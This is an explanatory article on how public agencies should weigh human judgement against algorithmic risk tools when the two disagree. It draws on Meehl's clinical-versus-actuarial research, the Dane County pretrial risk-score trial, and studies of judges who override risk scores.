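# When human evaluators and algorithmic tools disagree: which result should a public agency act on?

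## What it means for a person and a tool to disagree about a case

Public agencies decide many individual cases. A judge releases an arrested person or sets bail, a call screener sends a social worker to a family or closes the file, and a benefits office pays a claim or holds it for a fraud check. For most of the history of government, people made these decisions without algorithmic tools, but in many offices a tool now also assesses each case. The tool is a formula or computer program that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a score, a category or a recommendation. Some tools are points scales that a clerk could add up by hand, while others use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones.

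When the person and the tool point to different actions, the agency must choose one and needs a basis for the choice. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Coglianese argues that a tool should be compared with actual human decision-making, which is subject to fatigue and bias and often hard to explain, because no ideal decision-maker is available. Errors by either the tool or the person are therefore no reason to prefer the other until someone has counted the errors of both on the same cases.

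### The human-only result, the tool's result and the aided decision

The human-only result is the decision a person reaches without seeing the tool's output. The tool's result is the decision that follows from the output alone. The aided decision is a third result, which a person reaches after seeing the output.

A tool's score becomes a result only when someone has decided which scores lead to which action. In bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges may receive a risk assessment with three scores. A fixed formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, treat that recommendation as the tool's result. If the county changed the formula, the same scores would produce a different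 result in some cases. A disagreement case is therefore one in which the person's result and the tool's result would lead the agency to act differently. A judge who finds a defendant a little worrying and a tool that gives him a middling score do not disagree if both assessments lead to release.

Once an agency's staff start using a tool, its files fill with decisions the tool may have influenced, so those files are not a reliable record of what staff would have decided on their own. In Dane County, the judge saw the tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen part of the hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5 per cent when the judge had. Ben-Michael and colleagues put the standard error of that 5.6-point gap at 2.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

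An analyst who treats decisions made with the tool's help as if people had made them alone will undercount disagreements and will not know which ones are missing. A judge may have deferred to the tool when he was least sure, in which case the remaining disagreements are those where he was most confident. Or he may have deferred when he had a long list of cases and it was late in the afternoon. The case files look the same either way. An override, meaning a person's decision to act against the tool's result, also reflects a judgement that the tool may already have influenced.

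### Why only the disagreement cases count

Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, with a human-only result and a tool's result for each. Flagging a case means concluding that the agency should act. A false alarm is acting against someone when action was not warranted, and a miss is failing to act when it was. Suppose also that someone knows how every case would have turned out if the agency had not acted.

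The person and the tool agree in 800 cases. The agency would act the same way and make the same mistakes in those cases whichever one it followed, so those cases don't help decide which one to follow. There may be many such mistakes, and they matter a good deal to the people affected.

The person and the tool disagree on the remaining 200 cases. In 150 of these, the tool flags the case and the person does not, and 45 turn out badly. In the other 50, the person flags the case and the tool does not, and 10 turn out badly. If the agency follows the tool, it acts only on the first group, so it catches 45 bad outcomes, misses 10 and raises 105 false alarms. If it follows the person, it catches 10, misses 45 and raises 40 false alarms. Following the tool therefore catches 35 more bad outcomes but also raises 65 more false alarms.

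Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms the agency considers as bad as one miss. The tool is better if the ratio is above 65/35, or about 1.86, and the person is better if it is below. Counting all errors equally sets the ratio at 1, which favors the person, who makes 85 errors to the tool's 115. Anyone who compares two processes by accuracy alone is using a ratio of 1, often without saying so.

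Now take a ratio of 2, so that each miss counts as two false alarms. The errors in the disagreement cases are then equivalent to 130 false alarms if the agency follows the person and 125 if it follows the tool. But the agency can follow a different side in each group. If it follows the person in the first group and the tool in the second, it acts in none of the 200 cases. It then has 55 misses and no false alarms, for a total of 110, which is 20 lower than following the person throughout and 15 lower than following the tool throughout.

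| Rule for the 200 disagreement cases | False alarms | Misses | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 2 | Cost at ratio 3 | Cost at ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person governs | 40 | 45 | 85 | 130 | 175 | 265 |
| Tool governs | 105 | 10 | 115 | 125 | 135 | 155 |
| Act only if both flag | 0 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 165 | 275 |
| Act if either flags | 145 | 0 | 145 | 145 | 145 | 145 |

The reason is that acting on a group is worthwhile only when the share that turns out badly, p, exceeds a threshold set by the cost ratio, c. Leaving the group alone costs pc per case and acting costs 1 − p, so acting costs less when pc is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p exceeds 1/(1 + c). At a cost ratio of 2, the threshold is one third. The shares in the first group (30 per cent) and the second (20 per cent) are both below it.

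As the ratio rises, the best rule changes twice. Above 2.33, the best rule is to act in the first group, which means following the tool. Above 4, it is to act in the second group too, so that a flag from either side is enough. With these numbers, always following the person is not the best of the four rules at any ratio. If the two shares were swapped, the same would be true of always following the tool. The best rule can therefore depend on which of the two flagged the case, and a single verdict on who is better overall can hide this.

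### What real agencies do not know

No real agency knows the outcome of every case, as the example assumed. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe how he would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

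Suppose the invented agency has followed the person so far, and that acting means detention. It released the 150 defendants whom only the tool flagged, so it can count the 45 whose cases turned out badly. It detained the 50 whom only the person flagged, so it cannot know that 10 of those cases would have turned out badly. (If it had followed the tool, it would know the outcomes for the 50 but not the 150.) At a cost ratio of 2, the agency needs the missing figure to tell which is better overall. The tool is better if fewer than 12 of those 50 cases would have turned out badly, and the person is better otherwise. Randomised trials and some statistical methods can reduce this uncertainty, but the agency's ordinary records cannot remove it.

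Selective labels also affect the tool itself. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates how likely the outcome is among people whom an earlier decision-maker had already sorted, rather than among everyone.

Even when an outcome is observed, it may not be the one the agency cares about. That outcome is often hard to measure, so the tool's designers choose a measurable proxy for the tool to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) mentions re-arrest as such a proxy in pre-trial risk assessment. Re-arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant, because police miss some people who offend and arrest some who have not. When a judge and a tool disagree, the judge may therefore be assessing something other than the likelihood of re-arrest. If the agency scores both against re-arrest, it gives the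 tool an advantage, because the designers fitted the tool to predict re-arrest.

Private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the tool does not, can be a reason to favor the person's judgment. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a program that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer without taking account of the patient's family history, which the dermatologist may know. Knowing that history may give the doctor a reason to depart from the program's result, but people can also give weight to facts that predict nothing. Psychologists have spent most of a century studying how often they do.

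### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl used "clinical prediction" to mean a specialist's informal judgement, and "statistical" or "actuarial" prediction to mean a rule that combines recorded facts according to past rates. A later article by Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, defines the two by how they combine data. An interviewer's impressions, once recorded as ratings, can go into a formula as easily as a test score can.

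People then disagreed about whether statistics applied to individuals at all. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out the two sides. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique in that sense, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too. Hill's reply is hard to escape for anyone who claims expertise from past cases, as long-serving officials usually do.

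Meehl counted between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's summaries of several. In one, university counsellors forecast the marks of 162 first-year students using an interview and a thick file of test results, while a clerk put two numbers per student into an equation. The two sets of forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the counsellors' extra information gave no detectable benefit in this study.

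In another study, seeing a tool's output changed people's predictions, but they did not simply adopt it. Fourteen counsellors forecast the marks of 543 students, and eleven of them were less accurate than a two-variable equation. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. But poor forecasters who could use the actuarial table improved to the level of the good ones.

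An older parole study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess shows how a comparison between people and a tool can depend on the direction of error. Burgess took 1,000 cases from Illinois prisons, counted how many of 21 factors favoured each man's success on parole, and compared the count with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. In Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists were right in 85 and 80 per cent of the cases where they predicted success, against 76 per cent for the count. Where they predicted failure, they were right in only 30 and 51 per cent, against 69 per cent for the count. Unlike the count, the psychiatrists could also label a case doubtful. Recht gives the count's figures as 86 and 51 per cent, rather than 76 and 69, for a rule that required ten favourable factors. A different cut-off may explain the discrepancy, and if so, the tool's result depends heavily on the cut-off someone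 chooses.

Meehl thought the evidence was too thin to support a sweeping law. Nearly all the studies concerned reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and he complained that nobody knew how skilled the clinicians in them were. Much more evidence is now available. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, covering 136 comparisons. By Recht's account, the mechanical method was clearly better in 46 per cent of them, the two were roughly level in 48 per cent, and the clinicians were clearly better in under 6 per cent. A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, found that statistics did better in 52 per cent of 48 comparisons and clinicians in 10 per cent, with the remaining 38 per cent level. These results give good reason to expect that a sound formula will at least match an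 unaided specialist on average, but weaker reason to trust any particular formula. Because so many comparisons were ties, the formula's advantage in many settings would be its lower cost.

Meehl described a kind of case in which a person should predict better than an actuarial table. The table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going close to zero. The table still gives 90 per cent, because broken legs are too rare to be included in it. The broken leg has since become the standard example of private information that is both rare and decisive.

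He thought clinicians should not depart from the table every time they believed they had seen a broken leg, because people think a case is special far more often than it is. He proposed keeping a record of the disagreement cases to see how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and ignoring their judgment in those cases if their record is worse than the table's.

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition once both sides accept Meehl's terms. In a group of cases with identical recorded data, the outcome occurs in some share q of them. Someone who may use only those data has to predict the same thing for every case in the group, so the average score depends only on that prediction and q. The best prediction is whichever scores best against q, and that is a statistical rule. For instance, if forecasters state probabilities and are penalized by the square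 of their error, the best forecast is q itself. The threshold of 1/(1 + c) in the invented example comes from the same reasoning, with the cost ratio as the scoring rule.

The proof assumes that the agency knows q and that the person and the tool work from the same data. Nobody knows q in advance, so the agency has to estimate it from past cases, and Recht notes that such estimates go stale as populations change. The data may also differ. A clinician who can see the plaster cast can group cases more finely than the table does, and the proof then doesn't establish which of them will do better.

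Recht's larger complaint is that judging by averages decides the comparison between evaluator and tool in advance, although the person affected by a decision cares about one case. An agency with thousands of cases cannot easily avoid averages, because any rule it adopts will produce some number of false alarms and misses, whether or not it counts them. The complaint has more force against the idea that those counts include everything a judge or doctor properly considers.

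### The rules an agency could adopt

The simplest rule is that the person decides and the tool's result is at most advice. Another is that the tool's result is final. Debevoise & Plimpton would allow this where delay is dangerous and the person may be impaired, as when a delivery truck pulls over because its driver has fallen asleep.

A presumption is looser than either, because it lets one result stand unless someone gives reasons for departing from it. A presumption for the tool would let a caseworker override a score by recording what the score left out. A presumption for the person would let a supervisor set aside the caseworker's decision because the tool flagged the case, provided the supervisor also gave reasons. Written reasons are useful beyond the single case because they supply the record that Meehl asked for.

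The agency might instead send every disagreement to a third review by another official or tool. The invented agency would have to pay for 200 such reviews per 1,000 cases, and none would catch a case where the person and the tool had made the same error. A reviewer with no more time or information than the first two adds only another opinion, and one who sees the tool's output before deciding is making an aided decision.

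Last, the agency can divide the cases between people and the tool. It might do so by subject, leaving to people the kinds of case in which private information is common, or by the direction of the disagreement. Debevoise & Plimpton suggest that a suspicious mole should go for biopsy if either the doctor or the program classifies it as cancerous, because a needless biopsy does little harm and a missed cancer can kill. Where acting does grave harm, the same reasoning supports acting only if both the person and the tool flag the case. Such rules are easy to apply because an official can see the direction of a disagreement at the moment of decision. To choose the right rule, however, the agency needs the rate of bad outcomes in each direction, and because of selective labels it can usually observe only one.

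## A trial of judges and a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a trial in Dane County randomly determined whether the official at a bail hearing saw a tool's recommendation. Such random assignment can recover some, but not all, of the information hidden by selective labels. The official is a court commissioner, though most of the published analyses use the term "judge". The commissioner mainly chooses between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit a set sum with the court before release, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

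### The Public Safety Assessment

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development. Its designers used past data on criminal histories, new crimes and missed court dates, according to the Access to Justice Lab, the Harvard Law School group that ran the trial. The PSA uses nine factors covering the defendant's criminal record, current charge and age. It does not use race or gender.

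From these it produces three scores. Two rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime. The third is a flag for violent crime, either on or off. A formula called the Decision Making Framework turns these scores into a recommendation, taking account of state law, local policy and the county's resources.

Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use the PSA statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). The council, which brings together the county's justice agencies, concluded in 2014 that its bail process lacked a validated risk tool. It wanted a local test because a tool that worked elsewhere might have unexpected effects in Dane County.

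### The trial and the disagreements

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, describes it as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The same judge decided all the hearings, half with the PSA's output and half without it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, explains that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had the assessment whenever the judge did. The difference between the two halves therefore includes any effect the tool had on what the lawyers argued.

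Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing at which the tool was available. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an assault on his partner, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The official called it a close call, followed the assessment and ordered the signature bond. Comparing the trial's two randomly assigned halves can show the assessment's average effect, but not its effect on this defendant's case.

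Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in each half, with percentages of all hearings in that half.

| Judge's decision | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the recommendation: signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
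| Without the recommendation: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| With the recommendation: signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| With the recommendation: cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Without the recommendation, the judge and the tool disagreed in 284 of 943 hearings. Only the tool favoured cash bail in 195 of these, and only the judge did in 89. With the recommendation, they disagreed in 232 of 948 hearings, which accounts for the 5.6-point rise in agreement. But the judge imposed cash bail about as often in both groups, at 25.2 per cent without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it. The tool therefore mostly affected which defendants had to pay and had little effect on the number who did.

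### Comparing two error rates without knowing either

In this trial, a miss occurs when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then fails to appear in court or commits a new crime. An analyst can count the misses in each half from court records. A false alarm occurs when a judge sets cash bail for someone who would have appeared and committed no new crime on a signature bond. No record shows who those people are, but randomisation still lets an analyst compare the false alarms in the two halves.

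In an invented example, 2,000 defendants are split at random into two groups of 1,000. In the first group, a judge who doesn't see the recommendation gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 150 commit a new crime and 600 do not. In the second, a judge who sees it gives them to 740 people, of whom 135 commit a new crime and 605 do not. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduces misses from 150 to 135.

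Let W be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows W, but because the groups are random, it is the same in both apart from chance. The people counted in W who did not receive signature bonds are false alarms, so the unaided judge has W − 600 false alarms and the aided judge has W − 605. The unaided judge has raised 100 false alarms if W is 700 and 200 if W is 800. The analyst can compare the judges without knowing W, because the aided judge has five fewer false alarms whatever W is, and 20 fewer errors in all.

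The same reasoning works for any cost ratio. Let M be the share of hearings that end in a signature bond followed by trouble, and G the share that end in a signature bond without trouble. With c as the cost ratio and one false alarm as the unit of cost, showing the judge the recommendation changes the average cost by

c × (M with − M without) − (G with − G without).

Every term in this expression is observable.

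The argument assumes that the recommendation affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If hearing about a bad score frightened defendants into behaving better, W would differ between the groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the trial's design guarantees this assumption. That claim seems a little strong, since both lawyers could see the assessment and the official in the Urban Milwaukee report mentioned it aloud in court. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect that hearing about the score changed defendants' later behaviour much.

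A more serious worry is that a judge who sees the tool's output in every second case may learn how it scores people and use that knowledge in the other cases. The tool would then partly inform even the decisions made without its recommendation, and the trial would understate its influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their data to first arrests to make this less likely, and they cite evidence from the earlier analysis that it was not a problem. But a judge could still learn from some defendants' scores and apply that knowledge to other defendants, even if the data include only first arrests.

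### Putting bounds on the tool's errors

The tool never decided a case by itself, so there is no third group to compare. The trial can only provide a range within which the difference between the tool and the judge must lie. The cases in which they agreed cancel out, so the uncertainty comes from the 284 disagreements in the unaided half.

In 195 of these cases the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcomes are on record. Let r be the number of these defendants who committed a new crime. In the other 89 cases the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. Let u be the number of these defendants who would have committed a new crime on a signature bond. The value of u could be anything from 0 to 89.

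If the county had followed the tool in all 284 cases, it would have raised 195 − r new false alarms and avoided 89 − u of the judge's. The net change is 106 − r + u. It would also have avoided r misses and added u. With one false alarm as the unit of cost, the tool's total cost minus the judge's is

106 + (1 + c)(u − r).

Setting u to 0 gives the lowest possible value, and setting it to 89 gives the highest. These are the bounds.

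Even with u at 0, the tool raises more false alarms than the judge unless at least 106 of the 195 defendants (54 per cent) committed a new crime. Only 25 per cent of all defendants in the data did, so the missing outcomes are unlikely to change a finding that the tool raises more false alarms.

Whether the judge made fewer errors in total is much harder to settle. At a cost ratio of 1, we can be certain of this only if r is below 53, or 27 per cent of the 195. That is close to the overall rate, and the rate among people the tool had marked as risky would probably be somewhat higher.

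Using the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation narrows the bounds. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, the aided judge followed it 89 per cent of the time and the unaided judge 85 per cent. The analyst therefore learns the outcomes of a larger share of these defendants from the aided hearings, and can apply them to both halves because the halves are random. By the table's figures, outcomes are then unknown for at most 7.4 per cent of all cases, instead of 9.4. The bounds on the difference in false alarms are therefore at most 7.4 percentage points apart, as are those for misses. The bounds for all errors together are at most twice as far apart, because each unknown outcome affects both counts in the same direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range further by using defendants' recorded characteristics, then widen it to allow for sampling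 error.

### What the comparison found

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's false alarms, misses or total errors. This was true for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime, and in each racial and gender group that Ben-Michael and colleagues examined. They also found no significant evidence that the judge became better at correctly overriding the tool, either when it recommended cash bail or when it recommended a signature bond.

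If the tool had decided alone, it would have raised substantially more false alarms than the judge on all three outcomes. This is unsurprising, because the tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. The extra severity counts against the tool because its misses generally did not differ significantly from the judge's. But the severity comes from the county's formula as well as from the scores, and a formula that recommended cash bail less often might compare better with the judge.

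Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how bad a false alarm must be, relative to a miss, before the data establish that the judge is better. The table gives both their measure and its inverse, the cost ratio. The figure for new crime comes from the version published in September 2025, and the other two from an October 2024 version.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Misses that one false alarm must equal | Cost ratio at or below which the judge is better |
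|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| New crime | 25% | 1.78 | 0.56 |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 | 2.86 |

For violent crime, the judge does better than the tool even if the county considers a signature bond followed by a crime twice as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. For new crime of any kind, the comparison favors the judge only if the county considers the unnecessary cash bail nearly twice as bad as the other error. Many people do think that punishing someone for a crime he would not have committed is the worse mistake. But the published paper's headline claim, that the tool's decisions are less accurate than the judge's, is stronger than this result supports, because the overall comparison for new crime is inconclusive when the errors are weighted equally.

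The data did not establish that the tool was better than the judge at any weight, from counting a false alarm as a hundredth of a miss to counting it as a hundred misses. The judge was not necessarily better throughout that range. When the weight is high, which of them did better depends on how many of the people given cash bail against the tool's recommendation would have committed a crime, and the trial cannot show that.

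The tool's false alarms were a particular problem for non-white defendants. For them, its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's on new crime and new violent crime, even though the tool does not use race as an input. For white defendants and for women, the comparisons on new crime and missed court dates were inconclusive. In one large American city, overriding a risk score made most of the judges who did it less accurate, so the judge's performance in Dane County does not mean that judges generally improve on risk scores.

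The method can assess any rule that gives a computable decision in every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also used it to assess Llama 3, an open-source large language model. They gave the model the same inputs the PSA uses and told it to act as a Dane County judge. They instructed it to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and to require cash bail if the risk of a missed court date or a new crime was too high. The model had to answer 0 or 1 and explain its decision.

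Llama 3 raised substantially more false alarms than the judge for every outcome and in every group, and its misses generally did not differ significantly from the judge's. The experiment used a single prompt and a model from 2024. The prompt did not define "too high", so the model had to choose its own cut-off, and part of its tendency to raise false alarms may reflect the wording. The result is good evidence against using an off-the-shelf model as a judge with only a paragraph of instructions, but much weaker evidence about a model fitted to the county's own outcomes.

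### When to follow the tool

Even a tool that does worse overall might do better in some group of cases. Because the trial gives only a range for the tool's performance, Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a cautious rule. The county keeps the judge's decision by default and follows the tool in a group of cases only if a statistical test shows that doing so would reduce the loss from wrong decisions, even under the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes. That assumption is that every defendant with an unknown outcome would have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond.

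They searched for the best rule of this kind that used only the three PSA scores, and required that a higher score never change "follow the tool" to "do not follow it". For new crime, the resulting rule is to follow the tool only when the violence flag is on and the other two scores are fairly high, and otherwise to use the judge's own decision. The guaranteed benefit is only about four fewer errors per 1,000 cases, and even that is probably an overestimate, because they used the same data to choose the rule and to measure its benefit.

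They also asked when a county should show the judge the recommendation at all. For new crime, the answer was similar. Showing it only for defendants with high scores would prevent about 10 errors per 1,000 cases. For missed court dates and violent crime, the larger estimated gains came from showing it at low scores, which would prevent about 32 errors per 1,000 cases for missed court dates and 23 for violent crime. Because the judge at a hearing either sees the recommendation or does not, the county would first have to decide which outcome it cared about most.

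Caution of this kind favours whichever side is the baseline. If a county already followed the tool, it could use the same reasoning to keep doing so wherever the judge's advantage was unproven, and so make different decisions on identical evidence. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention an alternative called minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best available choice. Suppose that, for some group, following the tool instead of the judge could lead to anywhere from six fewer errors per 100 cases to two more. Under the cautious rule, the county keeps the judge because the tool might do worse. Under minimax regret, it follows the tool, because wrongly following it adds at most two errors, while wrongly rejecting it leaves up to six unprevented. A county that prefers the cautious rule needs another reason to treat the judge as the default,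 such as the law or the judge's accountability.

### The final results and the limits of cash bail

Ben-Michael and colleagues present their figures as an illustration of the method on interim data. Griffin and colleagues had already reported on the full trial in January 2024. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the assessment was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

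These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. Defendants committed new crimes in 28 per cent of the cases with the assessment and 27 per cent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. There were also no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not sort defendants well, because people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. That comparison covers defendants who spent at least one day out of jail while their cases were open. Some with high scores may have spent less time free and so had fewer chances to miss a hearing, which would make the scores seem less predictive than they were.

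The other explanation is that cash bail did little to change defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. Imai and colleagues had earlier called such defendants preventable cases, and divided the rest into risky cases, who would misbehave either way, and safe cases, who would not misbehave at all.

If that estimate is right, the counts of errors above overstate what a good bail decision can achieve. In those counts, cash bail is correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if he would also commit it under cash bail. The invented agency's rule, to act when the share of bad outcomes exceeds 1/(1 + c), assumed that acting would prevent them. If only 5 per cent of outcomes are preventable, imposing cash bail on an average defendant makes sense only when c is above 19, meaning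 that the county regards one preventable offence as worse than 19 needless bail orders. Some groups of defendants may contain more preventable cases than others. A tool that looked for preventable cases would be more useful at a bail hearing than one that predicts who will offend, but Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that identifying them requires stronger assumptions than their method makes.

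Cash bail also differs from detention. Some defendants pay and go home, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The count of false alarms does not distinguish between a defendant who pays $300 that afternoon and one who cannot pay and stays in jail for weeks. It also leaves out drug testing, monitoring and stay-away orders, which a judge can impose without requiring cash. The same tool could produce different results in a county where judges order outright detention or set much higher cash bail.

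Dane County expanded its use of the risk score before the trial's outcome was known. A county memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. The researchers still had a two-year follow-up ahead of them. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, which reports the trial's findings, commissioners may use the scores but do not have to follow them.

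## Judges who overrule a risk score in a large American city

Years before the Dane County results came out, a comparison in New York City strongly favoured an algorithm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The model used facts the judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

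Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed the problem of selective labels by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. New York judges hear whichever cases come up on their shift, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Court records show which of the lenient judge's 90 missed court. An analyst can use the model to pick out the ten riskiest of the 90 and count them as jailed, which leaves 80. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model was better than the strict judge at identifying the additional people to jail. But the lenient judge chose the first ten people to jail, so the method tests the model only on whom to jail beyond those ten.

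The study's best-known results come from a fuller simulation, in which the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here includes missing a court date. These figures are from *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, and thought a city could achieve these reductions while narrowing racial disparities.

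The simulation assumed that the city would follow the model in every case. It treated each decision as a choice between release and jail, leaving out whether to set bail and at what amount, as a Bureau of Justice Assistance digest of the work explains. It also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, largely from released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed some people for good reasons that were not in the records, those people were riskier than their records suggested, and the simulation made the model look better than it was.

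Courts mostly use risk assessment tools as advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions, because judges who see its results may ignore them or overrule them in the wrong cases.

### Sixty-two judges and a local tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a tool's recommendation and were free to overrule it. Their 2023 working paper of the same title gives the detailed estimates. They describe the city only as a large one in the mid-Atlantic region that was among the first in the country to use a pretrial risk tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

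The city developed the tool itself, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The tool adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, previous convictions and whether he was already on probation. It turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime. It recommends detention if the new-crime score is 6 and release otherwise, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

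Judges received the scores in a report that also contained private information, including details of the alleged offence, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial officer. They usually decided from this report before the hearing, a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Angelova and colleagues call either outcome misconduct.

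The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent of all recommendations. Out of every 100 defendants, the tool recommended detaining about 16. The judges released about nine of those 16 and detained about ten of the other 84. They therefore detained slightly more people than the tool recommended, and more than half of those they detained were people the tool had recommended releasing.

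### Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate

A judge may override a tool because he is more lenient than its designers, or because he thinks its scores are wrong about who is risky. To separate the two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 90 per cent of defendants with a rule that releases the 90 per cent with the lowest scores. If he ranks defendants by risk exactly as the tool does, the two misconduct rates will be the same, however lenient he is.

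Holding the release rate fixed also removes the need for a cost ratio. If two rules release the same number of people from the same group, each extra miss under one rule means it also jails one more person who would have behaved, which is a false alarm. The rule with fewer misses therefore also has fewer false alarms, so it is better at any cost ratio.

The tool would have released some people whom the judges detained, so selective labels are a problem here too. To address this, Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of judges to cases. Among defendants whose scores fell below a given cut-off, some judges released almost everyone and others released fewer. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group released against the share of those released who later committed misconduct. They drew a straight line through the 62 points and read off its value at a release rate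 of 100 per cent, which estimates how often the whole group would have misbehaved if the tool had released everyone in it. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

The estimate depends heavily on this step. When the researchers instead filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible assumptions, without using the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

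### What the overrides did

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. Most of them also did worse than a rule that released the same number of defendants at random.

| Estimate | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the tool | 90% | 6.1 points |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 points |
| Average effect of judges' discretion on misconduct | +2.4 points | 0.5 points |
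| Effect among the less accurate judges | +3.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Effect among the more accurate judges | −1.5 points | 0.7 points |

The average effect is a 15 per cent increase in misconduct among released defendants. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crime or only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. A more complex machine-learning model, built like the one in New York, outperformed 95 per cent of the judges.

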